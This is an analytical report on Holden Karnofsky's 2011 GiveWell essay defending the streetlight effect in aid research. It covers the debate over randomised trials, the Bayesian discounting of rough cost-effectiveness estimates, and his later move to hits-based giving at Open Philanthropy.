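# "In defense of the streetlight effect": Holden Karnofsky on giving where evidence can be found

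## What did the 2011 post argue, and what was it answering?

*In defense of the streetlight effect* is an essay that Holden Karnofsky published in late May 2011 on the blog of GiveWell, the charity evaluator he co-founded in 2007. The streetlight effect is the habit of searching where it is easiest to look instead of where the thing is most likely to be. People usually use the phrase as a criticism, but Karnofsky thought the habit was a good one in foreign aid. He argued that researchers should study the programmes they can study well, and he was not much troubled if aid spending shifted towards those programmes too. Five years later, as head of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, he advised funders not to require strong evidence if they wanted the largest successes, and he made risks from advanced artificial intelligence a priority.

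The essay appears under May 2011 in GiveWell's archive and in the list *All posts by Holden*. Its first reader comment dates from 30 May. Karnofsky was replying to a World Bank post whose first comments date from 25 May, so he must have written quickly.

GiveWell recommends a few charities to the public based on published evidence. In 2011 it was small and growing fast, with 102,506 visitors to its website in the second quarter by its own count, about three times as many as a year before. The blogger jefftk (2011) reported in *New GiveWell Top Charities* that GiveWell stopped recommending VillageReach that December, as the charity had all the money it needed for the time being. GiveWell replaced it with two charities whose work is about as easy to measure as aid gets: the Against Malaria Foundation, which supplies insecticide-treated bed nets, and the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative, which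 fights parasitic worms with pills.

The streetlight comes from a joke. In the usual version, a policeman finds a drunk searching for his keys under a streetlight. The drunk admits that he lost them in the park, but says this is where the light is. Garson O'Toole (2013) reports in *Joke: I'm looking here because the light is better* that the earliest printed version he could find appeared in the Boston Herald on 24 May 1924. In it, a man searches Copley Square for a $2 bill he lost on Atlantic Avenue, with no mention of a drunk. O'Toole found the drunk, the policeman and the lamppost together in a 1945 joke dictionary, where the drunk has dropped a quarter. In 1964 the philosopher Abraham Kaplan brought the story into the social sciences as "the principle of the drunkard's search".

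In aid research, the light is the randomised controlled trial (RCT), which assigns a programme by chance to some people or places and not others, so that the difference in outcomes shows its effect. Without random assignment, the cause of a difference is often unclear. If families who take out small loans end up richer than their neighbours, the loans may have helped them, or richer families may have been readier to borrow. When a lottery decides who is offered a loan, the two groups start out alike on average. But an RCT needs many people or places to assign, so it can test a programme across two hundred villages but not the trade policy of a single country.

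### Ravallion's complaint

*Poor Economics*, by Abhijit Banerjee and Esther Duflo, and *More Than Good Intentions*, by Dean Karlan and Jacob Appel, brought randomized controlled trials to a wide public in the spring of 2011. GiveWell's reviewer thought the second book was excellent (*More Than Good Intentions by Dean Karlan and Jacob Appel*). The trials also drew criticism, and on 31 May Lee Crawfurd listed seven critics and a spoof in *RCTs: The Backlash*.

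One of the seven was Martin Ravallion, director of the World Bank's Development Research Group. *Are we really assessing development impact?*, his guest post on a new World Bank blog, started from what he called the portfolio, which is all the projects that a government or donor pays for. Evaluators study projects one at a time. To judge the portfolio, they would have to add up the results, and Ravallion thought that doing so required two assumptions that are hard to accept.

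One is that projects do not affect each other. But a school may do more good if a road leads to it. Suppose that a road alone brings benefits worth 2, a school alone 3, and the two together 7. An evaluator who studies the road in a place that already has the school credits the road with 4 (7 minus 3). An evaluator who studies the school in a place that already has the road credits the school with 5 (7 minus 2). Both measurements are correct, but they add up to 9, although the two projects together brought only 7.

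The other assumption is that evaluators study either everything or a fair sample. Ravallion had never heard of anyone choosing a development project for evaluation at random. He argued that the choice depends largely on the method. The favoured tools suit programmes that some people get and others do not, with little spillover between the two groups. That leaves out most road building, dams, public-sector reform, and trade and industrial policy. Projects whose benefits take a long time to appear are also neglected, partly because evaluators, like everyone else, are impatient. In some countries, political objections to experimenting on people limit the choice further.

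Ravallion also took a sharper worry from the economists Jishnu Das, Shantayanan Devarajan and Jeffrey Hammer. The textbook case for government action rests on market failures, such as goods whose benefits spill over to people who did not pay for them. Spillovers also distort a trial's comparison between those who get a programme and those who do not. So trials may be weakest where governments have most reason to act, which would make the gaps in the evidence worse than random.

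Ravallion granted that the enthusiasm for evaluation was producing more studies, but he feared that it was also moving effort towards whatever the method could handle. He proposed "some 'central planning' in terms of what gets evaluated", with incentives to draw researchers towards neglected questions. Knowledge is a public good, and researchers who each choose their own questions will leave gaps in it. He cited as a precedent a World Bank effort that had steered evaluators towards conditional cash transfers, which pay poor families for meeting conditions such as keeping their children in school. He admitted that this may have been the easy case, since such schemes suit the favoured methods. For harder cases, he wanted evaluators to add other tools, including structural economic models and comparisons between countries.

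Chris Blattman, a development scholar with a widely read blog, introduced the streetlight image. He worried that advice to donors leans heavily on the evaluations that happen to exist, and that big donors listen to it. They might end up attacking the causes of poverty under the lamp post, where the evidence is, and neglecting the roots in the dark. His answer to whether a lamp post was still better than none was "Probably. Maybe. But not assuredly," and he put off his reasons to another day. The economist Marc Bellemare, who has used the same image, states the issue most exactly when he says that development economists question the research agenda, while few of them doubt the evidence from RCTs.

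### The replies at the World Bank

David McKenzie, a lead economist in Ravallion's own research group, gave the first answer the next day in the World Bank's *In defense of single project evaluations*. He began by asking who cares about portfolios. He argued that the portfolio as a whole matters if the question is whether the World Bank should exist. But most officials, he wrote, want to know which projects are working and which to add, given what is already under way, and a study of a single project suits that question well.

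To address interactions, McKenzie wrote the outcome as a function of many factors, Y = f(X1, X2, …, XN), where X1 is the project under study. Unless X1 has the same effect regardless of the other factors, any measured effect holds only for the conditions of the time. Those conditions include the exchange rate, business confidence and much else, and McKenzie saw no reason why a donor's other projects should matter more than these, outside upheavals such as the reforms after communism. This is a fair answer for an official deciding on the next project. It is less useful to one planning a road and a school together, and for that case McKenzie suggested varying both and testing for the interaction. A third World Bank economist, Berk Özler, pointed out in the World Bank's *Single projects vs portfolios: an artificial dichotomy* that this is a standard trial design. Four groups of villages, with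 the road, the school, both or neither, would recover the figures 2, 3 and 7.

McKenzie conceded that the sample was biased, with small, nimble charities evaluated more often than governments, and simple health and education projects more often than complicated policies. But he doubted that any good research had been lost as a result. He could not recall "a whole host of sensible evaluations" of roads, electricity or industrial policy that had been appearing ten years earlier and had since stopped. He saw many more people working on development, and a move away from cross-country growth regressions and descriptive work on household surveys. He added that he might well be wrong, since a portfolio of research is hard to evaluate for the same reasons Ravallion had given about portfolios of projects. If he was right, though, the new trials had mostly displaced weak work, and the topics that were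 hard to study were no more neglected than before.

Özler also thought researchers could gather evidence in areas that lacked it. For almost a decade, nobody had managed a randomised trial of microfinance, the lending of small sums to poor people, until Banerjee and colleagues did. He asked whether trials of roads, water or electricity would be so much harder.

### Karnofsky's argument

Karnofsky wrote as a consumer of research. A few days earlier, GiveWell's *Suggestions for the social sciences* (2011) had described the organization as a "customer" of academia that had no staff with academic backgrounds and had to base its decisions on what academics produced. Karnofsky used the same word in the streetlight essay. He thought most of the studies he had read used such doubtful methods that little could be learned from them. Many of the exceptions came from the "randomistas", a recent nickname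 for champions of RCTs.

GiveWell's *Microlending debate*, from earlier that month, shows what he had in mind. It traces the dispute over a 1998 paper by Mark Pitt and Shahidur Khandker, once the leading study of whether small loans reduce poverty. Khandker's 2005 follow-up credited microfinance with 40 percent of the fall in moderate poverty in rural Bangladesh. In 2009 David Roodman and Jonathan Morduch tried to reproduce the original result and got a slightly negative effect. Early in 2011 Pitt showed that they had made an error. Roodman admitted it but maintained that the study proved nothing about the loans. Thirteen years had passed since the study was published. The argument depended on technical details that few people could follow, and for most of that time outsiders could not see the full data and calculations. GiveWell concluded, among other things, that complexity counts against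 a study and that RCTs have the merit of being relatively easy to understand.

Karnofsky did not want a planner to send more researchers after questions "that they simply don't have the methods to answer well". He favoured inventing better methods, but objected to using poor ones on important questions because nothing better was available. Ravallion also wanted new tools, so they disagreed only about what researchers should do in the meantime. That disagreement was substantive, because structural models and cross-country comparisons are the kind of intricate work that GiveWell had learned to distrust.

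Karnofsky did not address the problem of interactions, and he accepted the biased sample as a worthwhile tradeoff. Part of the reason must be that he and Ravallion had different jobs. Anyone who wants to know what the average aid project achieves needs a representative sample of projects, but GiveWell only had to find some good ones.

Karnofsky gave two examples of what can happen when people build knowledge where they are good at building it. He was unsure whether decades of research had produced any useful general knowledge about how outsiders can promote women's empowerment in poor countries, but he guessed that cheap and convenient birth control, also a product of research, had done far more for empowerment. He also asked whether studies of political engagement in the United States had done as much for it as the research behind the internet, which led to petition sites and new ways of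 campaigning. He credited work of this kind with much of the world's growth in wealth and reduction in poverty, which bring benefits that nobody would know how to pursue directly.

These examples are weaker evidence than the essay suggests. Both concern the invention of technology, while Ravallion was writing about the evaluation of aid projects. A trial of textbooks or bed nets may be rigorous and still have far less reach than the contraceptive pill. Karnofsky also chose two successes in hindsight and included no failures for comparison. He did say that the claim about birth control was "just a guess", because empowerment is hard to measure. The examples do show that work on a tractable question can help with an intractable one that the people doing the work never had in mind.

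After discussing research, Karnofsky asked whether a preference for measurable programmes would spread from the people who study aid to the people who run it, and answered "Yes and no." Some programmes may be so plainly beneficial that aid agencies should carry them out without an evaluation. Others have benefits doubtful enough to need an evaluation but cannot be evaluated. Karnofsky was ready to "de-emphasize" these, even if they address important problems and might help.

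The argument depends heavily on which programmes count as plainly beneficial, and Karnofsky gave no examples. From Ravallion's list, a road to a cut-off district might qualify, in which case the essay offers no argument against building it. An industrial policy almost certainly would not, so it would get lower priority however much was at stake. An early commenter, who signed as Eric, pressed this point using the examples of pandemics and climate change.

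Karnofsky was willing to let some programmes go because he thought aid should supplement people's own efforts to deal with their problems. He rejected the idea that donors must take responsibility for every problem, including those that outsiders can do little about. He expanded on his reasoning shortly afterwards in GiveWell's *Why we should expect good giving to be hard*. There he argued that companies, governments, local people, big foundations and other donors have all had the chance to help before any given donor does, so whatever need remains is likely to be hard for a stranger to meet.

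"Helping with the most important problem" and "helping as much as possible" are therefore different aims, as the essay says outright. A donor who knows how much suffering a problem causes still does not know how much of it a given sum of money will remove. The usual measure of how much an action can be expected to help is its expected value, the sum of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability. Giving to a huge problem that a donor has almost no chance of affecting can have a lower expected value than giving to a smaller one that the donor can reliably reduce. The essay does not include such a calculation.

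Karnofsky turned to the joke about the drunk only at the end of the post. In the joke, the man is looking for one set of keys that he knows he dropped in the park, so searching under the streetlight is a waste of time. In aid, Karnofsky replied, "there are a lot of keys to be found", and much ground remains unexplored both inside and outside the light. His argument needs both claims, because even if there were many keys, there would be no reason to keep searching under the light if people had already found all the ones there. The premise looks sound for 2011. McKenzie, who knew the field from inside, thought economists were still far from knowing what works in many sectors, and Crawfurd estimated that "probably the vast majority" of aid money went to projects without a rigorous evaluation.

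Later in 2011, GiveWell checked a published estimate of the cost of treating intestinal worms, a programme as easy to measure as any. The estimate, from a chapter with 18 authors in a major report on health priorities, was $3.41 for each year of healthy life saved. GiveWell's staff found five errors in the spreadsheet, and correcting them raised the figure to $326.43. They thought the true cost lay somewhere between the two and still considered the treatment highly promising. The episode supports Karnofsky's low opinion of research that outsiders cannot inspect. It also shows that even an easily measured programme can have a badly wrong cost estimate for years.

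Karnofsky wrote that readers should take the essay less as a rebuttal than as a chance to set out his "worldview and biases". The essay is about what researchers should study and which programmes aid agencies should run. Individual donors come up only in a comment he added on 6 June, where he noted that GiveWell served them and that they are less well placed than governments and major donors "to take big risks". Around the same time, he described the typical GiveWell user as too busy with other things to do the research alone.

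## When is it rational to search where the evidence is?

Karnofsky's argument rests on a comparison he never wrote out. The numbers in this example are invented for this report. Suppose two searches cost the same. A search in the light has a 50 percent chance of finding something worth 1, and a search in the dark has a 5 percent chance of finding something worth V. Their expected values are 0.5 and 0.05 × V, so the dark search is better only if V is greater than 10.

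That threshold is the chance of success in the light divided by the chance in the dark, and it falls as people use up the easy finds. If the chance in the light falls to 20 percent, V only has to exceed 4. At 5 percent, searching in the dark is better whenever the find there is worth more than the one in the light. In the joke, the chance in the light is zero. When Karnofsky wrote that much ground in the light was still unexplored, he was in effect saying that the chance of success there was still high.

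The threshold depends just as much on the 5 percent, which is harder to know. If the true chance in the dark is 1 percent, V has to exceed 50.

Eric, the commenter who raised pandemics and climate change on GiveWell's blog, accepted the essay's reasoning for problems of roughly equal size. But he asked what donors should do when the problem without a tested solution is vastly larger than the one they can solve, and whether it would have been right to ignore AIDS before anyone knew how it spread. He also used a factor of ten, admitting that few things are ten times worse than malaria, AIDS or extreme poverty.

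Karnofsky called this reasoning sound. He replied that some actions are worth taking for their "sheer importance", even if nobody can evaluate them, and said this was what he had meant by obviously beneficial programmes. This is a bigger concession than it looks, because a programme against pandemics can be very important without being obviously beneficial. But he put most weight on Eric's admission that few problems are ten times worse than the familiar ones.

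The admission proves less than Karnofsky thought. V is the value of what a search would achieve if it succeeded, not the size of the problem. A vaccine against a disease no worse than malaria could be worth far more than ten times as much as a delivery of bed nets. Even if climate change is far worse than malaria, a donor's grant might make no noticeable difference to it. Karnofsky himself distinguished in the essay between helping with the most important problem and helping as much as possible.

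His other point, that individual donors are badly placed to take big risks, is easier to defend. In the example, a donor who pays for one search in the dark will probably get nothing, while a foundation that pays for fifty independent ones has a 92 percent chance of at least one find. The expected value per dollar is the same for both, but the foundation can also afford staff to track how the money is used.

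### Discounting rough estimates

On 18 August 2011 Karnofsky published a more formal argument, GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)*. He was writing against donors who multiply several guesses together and give to whatever scores highest. One of his examples came from Will Crouch of Giving What We Can, a group that recommended charities largely on published cost estimates. Crouch had noted that Deworm the World spent about 74 percent of its money on deworming programmes. Even if the charity wasted the rest, the cost of a year of healthy life would rise only from $3.40 to $4.60. Crouch thought this was still so cheap that he didn't need to look into the other spending before recommending the charity. The $3.40 was the worm estimate in which GiveWell found five errors later that year.

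Karnofsky objected that such calculations give a well-grounded estimate no advantage over a wild guess. He compared two restaurants, a new one with three reviews averaging 5 stars and an old one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the old one more. The website BeerAdvocate handles the problem by adding ten imaginary reviews to every beer, each at the site's average of 3.66. Under that rule the new restaurant would score 3.97 and the old one 4.70.

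Charities have no review count to plug into such a rule. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, wrote up the mathematics of a version that does without one. Besides the estimate itself, it requires a prior, which is what one believes about a programme's value before seeing the estimate, and a figure for how far off the estimate is likely to be. If both follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, the adjusted value is an average of the prior and the estimate. Each counts in proportion to the inverse of its variance, which is the square of its spread:

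adjusted value = (prior mean ÷ prior variance + estimate ÷ error variance) ÷ (1 ÷ prior variance + 1 ÷ error variance)

Suppose the prior has a mean of 0, representing the average programme, and a standard deviation of 1. A well-studied programme has an estimated value of 2 with a standard error of 0.5. The error variance is 0.25, so the estimate gets a weight of 4 against the prior's 1, and the adjusted value is (4 × 2 + 1 × 0) ÷ 5, or 1.6. A poorly studied programme has an estimated value of 10 with a standard error of 10. This estimate gets a weight of only 0.01, so the adjusted value is about 0.1, roughly one sixteenth of the well-studied programme's, even though the original estimate was five times as high.

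Karnofsky applied the formula to a puzzle called Pascal's Mugging. *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022) continues a version by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which a stranger in an alley promises Pascal 1,000 quadrillion days of happy life in return for his wallet. The promise is almost certainly false, but if Pascal simply multiplies its size by the probability that it will be kept, a large enough promise will always make paying look worthwhile. If the stranger offers something worth a million, and Pascal assumes a 99.99 percent chance that the offer is worthless, its expected value is still 100.

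Karnofsky thought this kind of caution was far too weak. He assumed that a claim of size X also has an error of size X, since the true value could easily be zero. The formula then gives an adjusted value of X ÷ (X² + 1), so claims above 1 deserve less attention the larger they are. The adjusted value is 0.5 for a claim of 1, about 0.1 for a claim of 10 and about a millionth for a claim of a million.

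In his November follow-up, GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry*, Karnofsky considered what happens when several equally rough estimates agree. If the estimates are independent, their errors partly cancel, and a donor can take higher claims seriously. But the upper limit on the adjusted value rises slowly, from 0.5 with one estimate to 1 with four. He added that cost calculations are rarely independent because they tend to share data and assumptions. He preferred to test a charity's story from many angles, as an investigative journalist would.

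This is a better argument for searching where the evidence is than the one about birth control and the internet. Where there is good evidence, errors are small enough for a high estimate to be informative.

Donors who give where evidence is scarce have a related reason to expect disappointment. Coverage Critic's *The optimizer's curse & wrong-way reductions* (2019) describes a result that Smith and Winkler published in 2006. Even if each estimate is as likely to be too low as too high, a donor who picks the highest of many will tend to pick one that is too high. The rougher the estimates, the worse this gets. Coverage Critic also doubts that precise probabilities can capture every kind of uncertainty. If that is right, a donor with little evidence may be unable to start from a precise probability such as 5 percent.

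### The prior decides the answer

Now suppose the poorly studied programme belongs to a field where results vary much more, so its prior has a spread of 5 instead of 1. The same estimate of 10, with the same error of 10, now gives an adjusted value of 2.0, which is higher than the well-studied programme's 1.6. The ranking reverses when the spread reaches about 4.4, even though the evidence for both programmes has not changed.

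The answer therefore depends on a number that Karnofsky said he could not usefully state. He believed that he had absorbed more experience than he could write down, and that a formal prior would leave most of it out. He also admitted that going with one's gut can be an excuse for believing what one wants. The admission is fair, but outsiders still have little to check, a problem he had complained about in other people's research.

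Some readers objected to the bell curve. Karnofsky had illustrated the formula with a chart that combined an estimate of 10, with an error of 1, and a prior with a mean of 0 and a spread of 1. The adjusted value is 5, which is nearly impossible under either the prior or the estimate. On the forum Less Wrong, where Karnofsky cross-posted *Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally (Even When They're Unbiased)*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that the prior and the evidence could not both be right, and that someone who gets such a result should suspect the model instead of averaging the two. Another reader took the chart to be an artificial example, which is probably how Karnofsky meant it.

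Carl Shulman, who wrote about risks of human extinction, made a more damaging objection in the comments on GiveWell's follow-up. Vaccination in poor countries appears to save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical charity in rich ones. But under a normal distribution, only one charity in hundreds of billions should be seven standard deviations above the mean. A donor who really held such a prior could never accept that any charity was a hundred times better than a good one, and would have to conclude that someone had faked the records of smallpox vaccination.

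Shulman also turned the argument into what he called a "Charity Doomsday Argument". For a few million dollars a year over a couple of decades, astronomers had found and checked 90 percent of the asteroids as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs. If humanity has a long and populous future, work like this must be enormously cost-effective. A normal prior rules out any charity being that cost-effective, so anyone who holds it must believe that humanity has no such future, which is a strange conclusion to draw from a view about charities.

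Karnofsky agreed that a normal prior is unreasonable if value is measured in lives saved. He suggested applying the normal distribution to the logarithm of the value instead, which allows for much larger differences. He thought his broad conclusion would hold under many other distributions. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Giving What We Can, thought that even the logarithmic version made great successes too rare and left no room for programmes that do harm. Nick Beckstead, another philosopher, found Karnofsky's prior fairly reasonable for health charities in poor countries, where donors already know something about the range of results, but he did not see how it could rule out work on preventing human extinction.

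They were arguing about whether the value of projects is heavy-tailed, meaning that very large values are rare but still common enough to affect the average. In another invented example, one project in 1,000 is worth 1,000 and the others are each worth 1. A crude assessment picks half of the great projects and 5 percent of the ordinary ones. About 99 percent of its picks are ordinary, but the other 1 percent raise the average value of a pick to about 11. If only one project in a million were great, the average pick would be worth 1.01, and the assessment would hardly be worth the trouble. The evidence is equally crude in both cases, so a donor cannot decide whether to act on it from its quality alone.

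Few people in the debate disputed that donors should try to do as much good as possible in expectation. Ord complained that Karnofsky had blurred the difference between that aim and a bad way of calculating it. Amodei answered that the practical question mattered just as much. He compared explicit calculation to explaining the Second World War by simulating every particle on earth, which is possible in principle but useless in practice.

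One of Karnofsky's arguments for preferring evidence does not depend on the prior. This preference rewards charities that let people examine their work. If donors simply follow the highest estimate, he argued, charities have a strong incentive to announce a promising programme and then hide how they run it. Donors also have little reason to pay for an investigation that might show the estimate to be wrong.

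### What trials do to the evidence

The formula is a rule for how a single donor should use existing evidence. In 2011, Ravallion had worried about which evidence gets produced, and he returned to that concern after moving to Georgetown University. In *Should the Randomistas (Continue to) Rule?*, Ravallion (2018) counted the evaluations of development programmes in a large database. Researchers had published about nine a year between 1981 and 1999, and about 271 a year from 2000 to 2015. About 60 percent of those since 2000 were randomised.

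Ravallion still thought that an unconditional preference for trials risks distorting the evidence that policymakers rely on. Even where trials are possible, researchers often find it easier to work with a local charity than with a government, so they may get an accurate answer only about the people the charity serves. He wanted researchers to choose questions based on gaps in knowledge, and then choose a method that suits the question.

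He also challenged the idea that a trial is always the more accurate choice. Random assignment removes bias on average, but a single trial's result can still be far from the true answer. In a Danish study, researchers divided 860 elderly people into two groups at random and did nothing to either. After 18 months, the death rates differed by an amount that would arise by chance only about three times in a thousand.

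An ordinary study, which compares people who chose a programme with people who did not, may be biased but can often use large existing surveys. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that such a study's estimate is too high by 1 on average with a spread of 1, while a small trial has no bias but a spread of 3. The biased study will be within 2 of the truth 84 percent of the time, and the trial only about half the time. Whether this holds for real studies depends on the size of the bias, which researchers usually do not know. GiveWell's experience with microlending suggests that the bias can be large and take years to uncover.

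David McKenzie, who had answered Ravallion in 2011, replied that randomised trials make up only 10 percent of the development economics papers in 14 journals. Ravallion answered that this missed his point. By "rule" he meant that champions of trials had persuaded people to rank methods in a fixed order with trials at the top, and a method can have that status even if most published papers don't use it.

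Both figures can be right, because one counts evaluations of programmes and the other counts all research on development. McKenzie's figure is good evidence that economists still study questions that trials cannot answer. The database also fits his earlier guess that trials had not displaced other work, since the number of evaluations using other methods also grew rapidly after 2000. However, the database probably misses some of the older evaluations. Neither figure measures how much attention a minister or a donor gives to the other 90 percent.

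### When a fair option stops the search

Even perfectly accurate evidence can narrow a search. Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues (2024), in *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration*, studied how this happens using a mathematical model, a laboratory experiment and forty years of genetics research.

In the model, several people choose among projects of unknown value over two rounds. After the first round, everyone sees what the others found, and any number of people can then profit from the same project. In one of the paper's examples, five people choose among five projects, each with a 70 percent chance of being worth 0, a 10 percent chance of being worth 6 and a 20 percent chance of being worth 15. If nobody knows any project's value at the start, the five spread out, and there is a 67 percent chance that at least one of them finds a project worth 15. Each person earns about 14.6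 on average over the two rounds.

Now suppose that everyone learns at the start that one project is worth 6. An unknown project is worth 3.6 on average, so anyone who tries one gives up an expected 2.4 in the first round. They gain a 20 percent chance of moving up from 6 to 15 in the second round, which is worth 1.8. Since that is less than 2.4, all five take the known project twice and earn 12 each. But a discovery would have helped all five, so the chance of one was worth 9 to the group. The group would be better off on average if one person explored, but that person would expect to lose, so each would rather leave it to someone else.

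Hoelzemann and colleagues tested this online in December 2024 with 180 participants, mostly students in Vienna. Groups of five searched five mountains for hidden gems and earned real money. Each mountain hid a topaz (60 percent chance), a ruby (20 percent) or a diamond (20 percent), in increasing order of value. In some rounds the researchers showed everyone what one mountain contained.

| What participants saw at the start | Effect compared with seeing nothing |
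|---|---|
| A topaz | No significant change |
| A ruby | Earnings about 5 percent lower; chance of finding a diamond 56 percentage points lower |
| A diamond | Earnings much higher |

Competition weakened the effect. When only three people could profit from the same mountain, a visible ruby no longer reduced earnings. It lowered the chance of finding a diamond by about 24 percentage points, but this result was of borderline significance. When only the first person to choose a mountain could profit, a visible ruby did not affect the chance of finding a diamond.

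The genetics data cover 5,519 diseases between 1980 and 2019. Tangier disease, which causes very low levels of "good" cholesterol, is an example of the pattern. In 1982 a study found a moderate link between the disease and one gene. Researchers focused on that gene and didn't identify the one that causes the disease until 1999. Early work on Gardner syndrome, a disorder of the colon, produced only weak leads. Researchers searched more widely and found the cause in 1991.

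Across the whole sample, diseases with a moderately promising lead by 2000 were 10.5 percentage points less likely to have a breakthrough than diseases with only weak leads, and breakthroughs took 1.7 years longer. The paper's abstract gives a gap of 16 points, but in the detailed results the gap is that large only for diseases with few researchers. For diseases with many researchers, the estimate is too imprecise to tell whether the effect disappears.

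A disease with a moderate lead might have no better gene to find, so the researchers looked separately at diseases for which someone had found a strong gene by 2019. The delays remained. They also used the fact that scientists tend to study genes shared with laboratory mice first, because it is convenient. This let them compare diseases whose early leads differed for reasons less related to the diseases themselves, and the effect was much larger, at 60 points. But the comparison group in this second analysis included diseases that already had their breakthrough before 2000, so the figure probably overstates the harm of a moderate lead compared with a weak one.

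For aid, these results favour Ravallion's idea of steering some researchers towards neglected questions, at least those that someone could answer. Berk Özler's suggested trials of roads and electricity would address such questions. A single researcher may prefer another study of a familiar programme, although everyone would learn more from the first good study of a neglected one. Karnofsky was objecting to research on questions that the available methods cannot answer. The experiment did not include this problem, because anyone who opened a mountain saw at once which gem it held. Researchers who study an industrial policy with inadequate methods still will not know whether it worked.

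## Why did Karnofsky later stop requiring strong evidence?

In 2011, Karnofsky defended giving where strong evidence could be found, on the assumption that many such opportunities remained. A year later, he thought GiveWell had already found most of the ones it could recommend. In *Some History Behind Our Shifting Approach to Research* (2012), he explained that only a few programmes, mostly in health and nutrition, had strong evidence behind them. GiveWell had spent more than three years looking for every charity that concentrated on those programmes. It recommended two and did not expect to find another soon. Governments often deliver such programmes themselves, and many charities let their funders choose their projects. When GiveWell asked charities what they would do with more unrestricted money, they often listed several possibilities and asked which one GiveWell preferred.

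Giving without strong evidence had therefore become more attractive to GiveWell. But researchers had plenty of untested programmes left to study, so Karnofsky's advice to them could still be right.

He had also begun to look beyond causes with strong evidence much earlier. On 8 September 2011, just over three months after the streetlight essay, he introduced a new arm of GiveWell's research in *Announcing GiveWell Labs*. GiveWell Labs would take about a quarter of the organisation's research time and could recommend any project in any field. Donors had already promised it at least $1 million. Karnofsky later recalled, in *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years* (2016), that GiveWell started considering the idea in February or March 2011, before the streetlight essay.

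Karnofsky did so partly because he wanted to reach larger donors. In *Why GiveWell Labs?* (2011), he wrote that GiveWell's existing research best suited people who gave less than $1 million a year. Those who gave more usually wanted to pay for whole projects. That year, GiveWell made contact with one such donor, Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. GiveWell reported that in 2012 it played a significant role in $1.1 million of Good Ventures grants to organisations outside GiveWell's top charities.

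Some readers worried that GiveWell would become less systematic in fields that are hard to measure. In *Objections and Concerns About Our New Direction* (2012), Karnofsky agreed that this was a real risk, but he thought the best opportunities were not necessarily where measurement is easiest. By September 2012, according to his *Recent Board Meeting on GiveWell's Evolution* (2012), most of GiveWell's research capacity was going into work that was in some way experimental. GiveWell Labs became the Open Philanthropy Project in August 2014 and an independent organisation in June 2017.

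### Hits-based giving

In *Hits-based giving* (4 April 2016), Karnofsky set out how Open Philanthropy chose its grants. He compared two hypothetical grants of $1 million. One is certain to prevent 500 premature deaths. The other has a 90 percent chance of achieving nothing and a 10 percent chance of preventing 5,000. Both have an expected value of 500 deaths prevented, at $2,000 per death, and Karnofsky would rate them equal.

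On this view, a funder has no reason to prefer a project just because it is safe or because it is risky. But Karnofsky suspected that much of the best philanthropy fails, and that a small number of enormous successes make up for the failures. He was willing to fund work that was more than 90 percent likely to fail.

The 10 percent figure is hard to check even after the money is spent. Ten such grants would all fail 35 percent of the time if each had a 10 percent chance of success, and 60 percent of the time if each had only a 5 percent chance. A funder who saw ten failures would therefore learn little about which chance was right, even though each death prevented would cost twice as much at 5 percent.

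Karnofsky expected risky giving to do well mainly because it had done so before. The Rockefeller Foundation funded research on farming in poor countries that led to the Green Revolution, a large rise in harvests. According to Wikipedia, which he cited, this saved over a billion people from starvation. The philanthropist Katharine McCormick alone funded crucial early research on the contraceptive pill. Conservative donors in the United States spent heavily on long-term efforts that changed the legal profession. Karnofsky chose these cases for the size of their effects, whether or not the effects were good.

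He also thought philanthropists were better suited to risky projects than other institutions were. A foundation does not have to make a profit or persuade a wide public, so it can back an untested idea and wait decades for the result. Venture capitalists take similar risks when they invest in young companies, where most of their investments disappoint and a few earn enough to cover the losses.

In July 2012, Karnofsky himself had pointed out a weakness in the comparison with investors. A bad investor loses money, but a foundation that chooses badly suffers no consequences except those it imposes on itself, so it can go on believing that its big success is still to come.

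He then listed rules that he considered sensible elsewhere but unsuitable for a funder seeking hits. Above all, he rejected the rule that a funder should have strong evidence before making a grant. Good evidence usually takes a long and well-funded effort to produce, so others have probably already explored and paid for any idea that has it. Some work, such as scientific research or attempts to change policy, is hard to test in advance. A funder who drops this rule also has to stop seeking a high probability of success, because it usually takes strong evidence to show that success is likely. Karnofsky would not defer to experts either, though he thought it a bad sign if none of them agreed with him. He also did not want his staff to avoid a grant because it was controversial or hard to explain in public.

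In 2011, Karnofsky valued evidence because it showed which programmes worked. Later, he also saw it as a sign that a programme had plenty of funders. That is a reasonable expectation, but GiveWell's own recommendations were exceptions. Bed nets had some of the best evidence in aid, and the Against Malaria Foundation could still use more money to supply them.

### Judgement in place of evidence

Without strong evidence, a funder has to rely on someone's judgement, and much of the essay is about whose judgement that should be. Open Philanthropy began by asking how important a problem was, how much other funders neglected it, and how tractable it was, meaning how much additional money could help. It then looked for a specialist who knew the field and the people in it. Karnofsky hoped eventually to leave most decisions to these specialists, such as Chloe Cockburn on criminal justice and Lewis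 Bollard on farm animals, but in 2016 he and Tuna still had to approve every grant. He wanted few people to decide because he thought a compromise among many would produce defensible grants but rarely extraordinary ones.

In Karnofsky's ideal case, a specialist he trusts is excited about a person whose approach few others appreciate. The idea sounds strange to Karnofsky, perhaps unattractive, but when he asks how it could fail, he finds that the specialist has already thought about those problems.

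Karnofsky also saw deep knowledge as the answer to his 2011 worry that the needs others have left unmet are probably hard to meet. He warned in 2016 that a funder with only a superficial understanding of a field may end up with the projects that everyone else turned down for good reasons. Only someone who knows the field well can tell those projects from the ones others overlooked.

But the trusted people may all think alike. Karnofsky and many of his staff belonged to the effective altruism community, whose members try to do as much good as possible, and he lived with friends who shared that interest. He refused to bar friends from advising him or seeking grants, since that would exclude some of the people whose opinions he valued most. Instead, staff were to tell decision-makers about such ties, look for the best counter-arguments and consult colleagues without them. He expected many outsiders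 to see Open Philanthropy as overconfident and underinformed anyway, and he admitted they might be right.

These precautions are sensible, but the people who apply them are the ones whose judgement is in doubt, and an outsider cannot easily check whether the precautions worked. Karnofsky had complained in 2011 about research that outsiders could not inspect, but he now accepted that Open Philanthropy's public explanations would often leave readers unsure whether a grant was a good one. Its staff had at first expected to publish an in-depth review of how each grant performed. In March 2018 Morgan Davis of Open Philanthropy reported that they had changed their approach after learning that a hits-based funder gains much less from holding grantees to account.
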